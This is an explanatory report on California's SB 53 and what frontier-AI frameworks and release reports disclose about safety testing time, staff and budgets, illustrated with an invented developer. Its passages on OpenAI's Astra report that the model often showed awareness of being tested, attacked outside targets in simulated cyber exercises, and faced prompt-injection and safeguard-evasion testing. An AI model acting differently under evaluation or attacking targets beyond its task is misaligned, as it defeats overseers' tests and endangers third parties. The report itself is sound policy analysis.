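# What California SB 53 filings can and cannot show about safety resource trade-offs

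## What does SB 53 require, and what counts as a safety resource trade-off?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the companies training the most powerful AI models to disclose how they handle the danger of very large accidents and misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, as La Nación reported in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described it as the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Developers must publish some documents and send others in confidence to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), but SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass before release.

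Outsiders want to learn from these documents how a company divides its resources between safety and everything else. Suppose a company called Alder plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model, then cuts them to three so it can launch on the date it promised customers. Would someone reading its filings learn about the cut?

### Who and what the law covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a company that builds on an earlier model must include the operations used to train that model. A large frontier developer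 is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to large frontier developers. If Alder had earned $400 million last year, it would only have to publish a short notice giving its web address, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The notice would not have to cover testing. From here on, this report assumes that Alder is a large frontier developer.

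The law's subject is catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
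- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. Much of what companies call safety work therefore falls outside the required disclosures. If Alder's five lost weeks were meant for checking whether the model gives biased or medically dangerous advice, the cut would probably not concern catastrophic risk.

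### The four channels of disclosure

| Document | Author | Recipient | Timing | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Anyone, through the developer's website | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Yes, except redactions |
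| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers; only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | Anyone, through the developer's website | Before or when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, except redactions |
| Internal-use summary: assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer communicates to OES | No |
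| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | OES; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; from 2027 OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised annual summary |

A developer can meet the transparency-report duty with a system card, which is a longer report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The duty applies when the developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than mainly development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore does not require a transparency report, even if staff use it heavily.

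Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law imposes no such duty for test plans or schedules. It also doesn't require developers to report a safety budget, headcount, amount of computing power or test length.

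### How the law came about

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was far more demanding. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the earlier bill's requirements. Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the system down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor checking Alder's compliance might well have asked for its test schedule.

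Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, attributes the veto to fear of stifling innovation, which was one of Newsom's reasons. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whatever their use, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

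He then commissioned a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Its work appeared in June 2025 as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the idea as a division of labour. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check what they claim. (The writers are not all at a distance from the subject: Cuéllar, one of them, has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, and another now works at OES.)

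On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that SB 53 would become a transparency bill along these lines. More changes followed before the final votes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the weakening came after lobbying by the technology industry, and the Assembly committee itself wrote that the changes answered opponents' concerns. The committee had earlier approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. Compared with that version, the text as amended on 5 September 2025 differed in thirteen ways:

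- Independent audits, due to begin in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models below the computing threshold fell outside the bill.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the Legislature annual recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027.
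- Several definitions became narrower, and "catastrophic risk" absorbed the separate term "dangerous capabilities".
- New exemptions appeared, among them those for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and lost share value.
- "Safety and security protocols" became frontier AI frameworks, which only large frontier developers must write. Disclosure duties became simpler, and smaller frontier developers got a lighter transparency report.
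- Certain kinds of critical safety incident now required actual harm.
- The ban on false or misleading statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- The bill now overrode local regulation of frontier models.
- Risk assessments for models in internal use left the public disclosures, and OES would receive confidential summaries instead.

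Some of these changes removed ways that Alder's decision might have become public. An auditor could have seen the test records, and the bill would have protected a contractor hired to run the tests who reported the cut. But the committee's list does not show that any duty to disclose budgets, staffing or test schedules was deleted. The late bargaining made the filings harder to check, but it does not seem to be why they omit information about resources.

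SB 53 appears to be unamended as of December 2026, though pressure to change it has grown. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). In September, Newsom signed two separate laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

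Federal law could still displace SB 53 wherever Congress validly overrides it. By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What counts as a trade-off

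A safety resource trade-off is a decision that gives safety work more or less money, staff, computing power or time at the expense of something else, such as an earlier release. Someone with access to the company's records could count each of the four:

- Money: the dollars that the company budgets or spends on safety work in a given period.
- Staff: the number of people assigned to that work, in full-time posts.
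- Computing power: the processor-hours that go to safety tests and safety research, as against training new models and serving customers.
- Time: the days set aside for an assessment, or the days between the start of testing and the release.

A company's "commitment" to safety, or the "priority" it gives to safety, is not on the list, because no ledger or calendar records it.

A trade-off can favor either safety or development. The Next Web reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave up development time for safety, which is as much a trade-off as Alder's decision.

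The quantities can also move in opposite directions, so even an accurate figure for one of them can mislead readers about the whole. Suppose Alder had planned to put five testers on the model for eight weeks, or 40 tester-weeks. If it puts fifteen testers on the shortened three-week schedule, it gets 45 tester-weeks, so total effort rises slightly even though the testing time falls by five weeks. Whether the tests get worse depends on what they are, since extra staff cannot speed up an outside evaluator who needs a month with the model.

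It is also hard to decide what counts as safety work, because some of it serves commercial goals. Engineers who stop thieves from copying a model reduce catastrophic risk and protect the company's most valuable property. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Two companies with identical staff could report very different safety budgets in good faith because they count such work differently. Comparing one company's budgets from year to year is therefore more reliable than comparing different companies, provided that the company has not changed what it counts.

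### Three claims that need different evidence

A critic who learned of Alder's decision might say that Alder spends little on safety, that it moved resources away from safety, or that commercial pressure made it do so. People move quickly from one of these claims to the next, but proving one does not prove the next. Commercial pressure can only have caused the move if Alder did move resources, but a company may also move resources for other reasons.

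The claim that a company spent little on safety is about the level of spending. Supporting it requires an amount, a period, and a definition of what counts as safety work. It also requires a baseline, such as the company's total research spending, what its rivals spend, or what the tests in its own plan would cost. For example, three weeks of testing may look short compared with the eight that Alder planned, but long compared with a rival's one. The story so far doesn't establish whether Alder spends little.

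A claim that a company moved resources away from safety compares the company's safety effort with its own earlier level or plan. If a company scheduled eight weeks of testing and stopped after three, the evidence would be a dated document showing the schedule, test logs showing when work stopped, some sign of where the freed time went, and a record of the decision. The record of the decision is needed because tests sometimes end early when they are finished or the equipment fails, and neither is a trade-off. The claim can apply to a company that outspends all its competitors on safety, and it need not apply to one that has spent almost nothing for years.

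Showing that commercial pressure caused the move requires evidence of why the people in charge made it. The best evidence is a record from the time, such as minutes, messages or a memo in which managers weigh the launch date against the remaining tests. Sworn testimony from someone who was present for the decision would also do, though a witness may misremember or have a motive to mislead. The evidence should also rule out other explanations, for instance that the new model turned out to be so similar to its predecessor that Alder could reuse old results. Commercial pressure caused the move only if Alder would have kept the eight weeks had there been no launch date to meet. A rival's launch in the same week fits the commercial explanation but is weak evidence for it, because launches are so frequent in a crowded industry.

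We know that Alder moved time away from testing to meet a launch date because the case is invented, but an outsider looking at a real company would have only its documents to go on.

### Where Alder would have to mention the cut

An incident report would not cover the change of schedule, because a critical safety incident is an event, such as a catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. Even if the model later caused a disaster, Alder would have to give OES only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. It would not have to trace the disaster back to the missing five weeks.

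The internal-use summary covers risks from Alder's own use of its models, so it would include tests for a public launch only if they also assessed those risks. Alder must summarise "any assessment" of those risks, so it has nothing to summarise if it never carried one out.

The transparency report comes closer, because Alder would have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It could do this accurately without saying how long testing lasted. It must state the release date, but not the day testing began or the day it was originally due to end. If the cut had left no time for an outside evaluator, readers would learn how much outside involvement remained, but not how much Alder had planned. A false claim to have tested for eight weeks would fall under the law's ban on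 materially false or misleading statements, but it is less clear whether leaving out the number of weeks would.

That leaves the frontier AI framework, where the answer depends on whether Alder wrote its eight weeks there or only in an internal project plan. SB 53 does not bind Alder to a figure in an internal plan, so Alder can change it without telling anyone. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments before deployment, but the description need not name a period. If Alder did put eight weeks in the framework, it must comply or risk a civil penalty, unless it amends the framework. If the amendment is material, Alder must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which may be after the launch. The law does not define "material", and Alder might argue that a change of schedule is not material. If that argument failed, Alder would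 have to justify the shorter period in public, but the law would not require it to mention the launch date.

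## What do the published frameworks say about safety resources?

If Alder has a binding promise to test for eight weeks, it will be in its frontier AI framework. Companies published such documents before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. SB 53 made publication mandatory for large frontier developers.

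### The ten subjects

The statute (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*) lists ten subjects that every framework must address, and four of them relate directly to safety resources.

| Subject | Bearing on safety resources |
|---|---|
| 1. National, international and industry standards | Little |
| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Indirect: a model that crosses a threshold creates work |
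| 3. Safeguards that follow from the assessments | Indirect: safeguards cost money and time |
| 4. Review of assessments and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use | Direct: time, and the power to delay a launch |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Direct: outside evaluators need time, access and usually payment |
| 6. Updates to the framework | Little |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Direct: security staff and equipment |
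| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Indirect: someone has to be on call |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure the company does all this | Direct: posts, authority and budgets |
| 10. Risk from the developer's own use of its models | Indirect: monitoring takes staff and computing power |

A developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law sets no minimum. A company has described an approach to third-party assessment whether it writes that it consults outside experts where appropriate or promises four named evaluators a month each with every model. Internal governance could mean one part-time compliance officer or a department of two hundred. The developer must do what it describes, but it can choose how exact the description is.

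### What five companies wrote

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, releasing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's summary lists the risks the framework covers as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The framework also describes the protection of model weights, incident response and tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities. The summary doesn't mention staff, money, computing power or test length, but the full framework may.

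OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI presents it as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

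Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, is not labelled as the company's SB 53 framework. A researcher at GovAI, a research organisation, concluded in the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document.

On 8 April, Meta presented its revised framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it significantly more rigorous than the original. Neither the introduction nor the governance section of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions SB 53. xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June, doesn't mention SB 53 either, although an earlier version did.

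| Company | Safety staff | Budget | Computing power | Minimum test time | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its own summary) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | No number | Blank | Blank | Blank | No decision-maker named; refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | No number; "dedicated insider risk teams" appear as a possible security measure | Blank | Blank | Blank | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
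| Meta (governance section) | "Sufficient" for the Director of Alignment and Risk; no number | "Sufficient"; no amount | "Sufficient"; no amount | No minimum; reports should describe time spent | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | "Risk owners"; no number | Blank | Blank | No minimum; a full risk assessment at least once a year | No decision-maker named |

No cell contains a headcount, a sum of money, a quantity of computing power or a number of days of testing.

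Meta makes the most specific commitment on resources. Its Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has "human, financial, and computational resources" that are "sufficient to perform state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This covers three of the four quantities in a safety resource trade-off and makes a particular officer responsible for them. But Meta does not define "sufficient", so an outsider could not tell from the framework whether ten people or a hundred would meet the commitment.

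Meta's second promise could be more useful to outsiders. It says the reports it publishes with its models will describe how it ran its evaluations, including "time and resources spent". If Alder had made the same promise in its framework, it would have to say something about the three weeks it spent on testing, but it would still have no reason to mention that it had planned eight.

OpenAI mentions resource allocation once, in its section on security. It says its security programme "applies a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", which almost any security department could say.

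The frameworks are more informative where companies acknowledge that safety measures can hinder other work. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it writes that higher levels of security "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted", because defenders can automate too and society can adapt if someone steals the model. Google's stated policy is therefore to accept weaker protection than it could provide, because stronger protection would slow its other work. For models that could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, it recommends exceptional security even though this would substantially hinder innovation. It adds that the whole field would have to do the same.

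Meta's table of risk levels also makes a safeguard depend on cost. For models at the highest risk level, "critical", the company promises tighter control of the model weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for the lower "high" level has no such qualification. Neither company gives an amount for these judgements, but the wording shows that cost enters the decision, which a promise of "sufficient" resources does not show.

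The power to stop a release matters because someone has to decide whether to delay a launch when tests are unfinished. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels and that its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Meta is clearer on this, but not entirely consistent. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Since the Director works under the Chief AI Officer, it's uncertain whether the Director could hold back a model that the Chief AI Officer wanted to launch.

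The GovAI researcher found no indication of who can block a deployment at Google or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, similarly judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the industry's frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

The promises about outside evaluators are just as loose. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, and Google says it will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". Either company could cut outside testing from a month to nothing for one model without breaking its promise.

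### Why vague wording is safer

Suppose Alder's lawyers are choosing between two drafts of its framework. One promises that five testers will examine every new model for at least eight weeks, and the other that qualified staff will test every new model sufficiently before release. If Alder moves up the launch and stops testing after three weeks, it has broken the first promise but can argue that it kept the second. Both drafts describe an approach to pre-release review, so Alder gains nothing under the law by being specific, and a cautious lawyer will choose the vaguer draft.

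The duty to comply creates this incentive. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said companies would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". The penalties are modest for companies this large, since a single maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. But even a small risk is a reason to avoid a commitment that brings no benefit, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety promise could harm it more than the penalty. Precise wording can also lead to disputes, as it did with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal department is in charge of updates to the document the company uses for SB 53.

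The incentive could explain the blanks in the table, but the companies have not said that it does. There is also an innocent explanation. Meta writes that it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, because the science is young and the right tests depend on what a model can do. Eight weeks might be longer than a small update needs and far too short for a model with an entirely new ability. This is a good reason not to fix the length of every test, but a weaker one for leaving out the size of the safety team, which doesn't have to change with each model.

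When a company does make a binding promise, outsiders learn more from it than from a voluntary one. A company that expects to cut its testing would be foolish to promise eight weeks of testing in a document it must obey, so the promise is some evidence of its intentions. The promise can also change what happens inside the company. If Alder's head of testing can point to a legal duty, a manager who wants to launch early has to argue with the lawyers as well. Anthropic made a similar argument in December 2025, writing that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

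A promise is more informative if someone would notice a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Even so, the law seems to make promises more informative when someone could check them. An exact figure in a statutory framework would be among the best public evidence of a company's intentions, though the law probably also makes exact promises rarer. The law adds much less to Meta's promise of "sufficient" resources, because a breach would be hard to prove unless, say, the Director had asked in writing for more computing power and been refused.

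### What changes between versions reveal

Readers can also compare a framework with its earlier versions, because a developer must publish and justify any material modification within 30 days. If Alder had changed "eight weeks" to "sufficient time", a reader with both versions could see that Alder had dropped the promise.

The statute does not require companies to keep old versions of their frameworks online, so comparing versions depends on someone having saved them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, compared two copies of OpenAI's framework web page from September 2026 and found only changes to formatting and related links. That check covered the web page, so it does not rule out an edit to the framework document itself.

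Companies also differ in how they explain their changes. OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog with its reasons for material updates within 30 days. Google DeepMind lists six changes at the end of version 3.1, including new risk levels and a higher security standard. It states a purpose only for the higher standard, which is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. Google also marked *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its blog post on the previous version, as updated on the day it published version 3.1.

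Comparing the two xAI frameworks reveals a lot. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with SB 53 and set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second condition was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and pass, but anyone with the test results could have checked whether xAI kept to it. The company planned to add more thresholds.

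By 30 June 2026, xAI had dropped both numbers. Its newer document requires risks to be "acceptable" before release but gives no figure for what is acceptable. It also no longer names the individual tests, and it omits a passage on public transparency and third-party review. That passage had also allowed employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

Under those conditions, if a model answered 1 in 10 of the restricted questions, xAI would have had to put time and computing power into improving it before launch, or else break its framework. Without the number, xAI has more freedom to decide that the model is good enough. The change does not show that xAI spent less on safety, because its models may have met both conditions easily and may still do so.

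The June revision also strengthened some of xAI's commitments. It requires evaluation before public release, commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. xAI also commits to protecting its models against state-sponsored attackers, whereas in the December version it claimed only enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the European code of practice, so xAI may have rewritten the document mainly for European regulators.

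Some of the wording in xAI's framework also appears in OpenAI's, which came out a month earlier. Both include the phrase "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but xAI's contains none, so a reader can't tell what xAI reviews. Such shared phrases are poor evidence of how a particular company works.

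Removing the only numerical conditions for release looks like a material modification. If xAI made the change on 30 June and the document is still its SB 53 framework, a justification was due by 30 July. The framework contains neither a justification nor a list of changes. That does not prove a breach, because the law allows a company to publish its justification elsewhere, and xAI may have made the changes in several steps. Even a published justification might not cover resources, because the law does not specify what a justification must contain. A statement that the company has aligned its framework with international standards might be enough.

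### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also change its safety promises without amending its statutory framework. Anthropic has had a separate Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic explained that the new framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond or differ from the law.

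Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, announcing version 3.0 on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. They explain that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. It also committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not meet those requirements, a pledge that version 3.0 dropped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

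A pledge to pause commits a company to giving up development time, and possibly revenue, if its safeguards are not ready. Dropping the pledge shows that Anthropic no longer wanted to bind itself to that trade-off, but not that it had ever reached the point where it would have had to pause, or that it had moved staff or money away from safety.

The reasons are in dispute. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical article, argues that a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. It also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them would have triggered burdensome requirements. If he is right, a strict commitment can create pressure to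 skew test results as well as to weaken the commitment itself. A company that must pause if a test finds danger has a reason to hope it finds none, and outsiders who read a reassuring result don't know about that pressure.

Anthropic announced the new policy, but the 30-day rule covers only the statutory framework. By July, Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which implies four revisions in less than five months. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify any of them unless it also made a material change to its Frontier Compliance Framework.

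It is unconfirmed whether the Frontier Compliance Framework changed when Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic's summary of the December text does not mention a pause, which suggests but does not prove that the text never included the pledge. If so, Anthropic could drop the pledge without changing its statutory framework. If the pledge was there and Anthropic removed it on 24 February, the company had to publish the new text and a justification by 26 March. Comparing the December framework with a copy from after that date would show whether the pledge was removed.

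The GovAI researcher who reviewed Google's framework thought it unnecessary for Anthropic and OpenAI to separate their statutory and voluntary documents, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to do the same. With two documents, a company can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one and keep the statutory one general. Anthropic's provisions for external review of its risk reports are in its voluntary policy, and OpenAI leaves the details of who approves a release to its Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI's reference to that appendix makes it part of the framework that SB 53 obliges the company to follow.

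## What do release reports reveal about testing and timing?

A transparency report describes what a company did for one model, whereas its framework contains promises about all of them. The report is therefore the first public document in which Alder would have to account for the tests it ran.

### What the report must contain

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires a large frontier developer's report to include eleven items. Seven are basic facts that every frontier developer must publish, from its web address to any restrictions on use. The other four are summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework.

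Only two of the eleven items bear directly on resources. The release date shows the latest that pre-release testing could have ended, and the summary of the "extent" of third-party involvement gives some idea of how much outsiders did. But the law doesn't define "extent", so Alder could write that two outside organisations tested its model for cyber and biological risks without saying that they had it for only two days. The summary of other steps is mainly useful for comparing what a company did with what it promised in its framework, as critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tried to do.

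*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists testing disclosures among the requirements dropped between SB 1047 and the final bill. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it. A company that publishes the number of days an evaluator had for testing usually does so voluntarily.

SB 53 requires a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing system cards, so the summaries the law requires appear among a lot of other material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests for catastrophic risk alongside results on health advice, teenage users and factual errors.

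Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether it has changed a model enough to require a new report. If Alder treated an update as minor, it would publish nothing, and outsiders might not know that it had faced that decision.

OpenAI published its report on Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model, as SB 53 allows. The law has no comment period, so unless a company chooses to publish early, readers who think the tests were too short can object only after customers have the model.

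The launch-day text may not be final either. By the end of September, OpenAI had logged six sets of changes to the Astra report. In one, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training ended, and in another, it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Anyone who wants to know what OpenAI told the public at launch needs a copy from that day.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra's tests

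Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to test Astra heavily, and its report is fairly detailed.

The most precise figure for testing time is Apollo Research's three days with a near-final version of Astra. Apollo tests models for deception and sabotage. For two of those days, it had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. It found little misbehaviour but did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model, because its time was limited and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested.

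The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It ran four tests without tools but could not complete those in which Astra works as an agent, using software to carry out long tasks. AISI warned that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough. In separate tests that simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets. When OpenAI published its report, AISI was still investigating how far Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake explained the attacks.

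| Outside evaluator of Astra | Time with the model | Version tested | Reported work | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final | Six test environments | Short window; model often aware of the test |
| UK AISI | Blank | Blank | Four tests of monitoring; two groups of alignment tests | Limited time; agentic monitoring tests unfinished |
| SecureBio | Blank | A pre-release version, one trained not to refuse, and two with safeguards | Biological knowledge, agentic tasks, refusals and manual review | Blank |
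| Irregular | Blank | Blank | Three suites of cyberattack tests | Blank |
| Gray Swan | Blank | A version with safeguards | 1,810 attacks through planted instructions | Blank |
| Four unnamed private firms | Blank | Blank | Attempts to defeat the safeguards | Blank |

Five of the six cells for time are blank, so the table shows whether outsiders took part but not how long they worked in total. It has no column for the number of testers because OpenAI doesn't report that number. OpenAI mentions a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and a survey of 14 outside experts, but those people helped it describe threats and set thresholds, so the figures are not a count of Astra's testers.

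OpenAI does give one figure for computing power. Part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. That equals 1,000 such chips running for a little over eight days. The total is higher because the figure counts only the model under attack, not the models that carried out the attacks.

The frameworks give no figure of this kind. But OpenAI publishes no matching figure for Astra's training or for its safety tests as a whole, so a reader can't work out what share of its computing power went to safety. The figure is also a poor basis for comparison with the next release. OpenAI points out that better attack methods find more weaknesses with the same computing power, so the figure could fall while the tests improve.

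Two other passages come close to describing a safety resource trade-off. OpenAI writes that it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour when Astra uses tools for customers, "with significant compute cost". It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until the work complied. OpenAI thus gave up computing power and development time for safety, but it does not say how much of either.

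OpenAI is more forthcoming about tests it dropped. It retired two cyber tests because recent models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. It is also replacing two biological tests with three new ones that it considers more relevant to real threats. It skipped the tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model released on 22 September. It says this is because Luna scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the tests for the less dangerous level.

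That explanation for Luna is plausible, and someone with both sets of scores could check it. Without a stated reason, the gap in Luna's results might have looked like haste. But OpenAI can explain only the omissions it chooses to mention. If a company planned a test but never began or mentioned it, readers of a release report would have no sign of it. Alder's five lost weeks are an omission of this kind.

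### Other releases in 2026

The public record of test lengths for other releases is less complete. The most convenient collection is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which gathers access periods stated in companies' and evaluators' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen checked and corrected parts of it, so individual figures may contain errors. The list also omits models with no published duration, so it may not represent the industry.

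The table below uses that collection for the February and April releases. "Unconfirmed" means the company may have published the fact, and "none reported" means OpenAI's report contains nothing on it.

| Release | Outside evaluators' time | Version they tested | Staff and computing power | Tests left out or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | UK AISI: 3 working days; US government evaluators: a one-week window | Two pre-release versions (Apollo) | Unconfirmed | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
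| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio: 2 to 9 April | Two pre-release versions | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | UK AISI took part; length unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | METR took part; length unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 by UK AISI |
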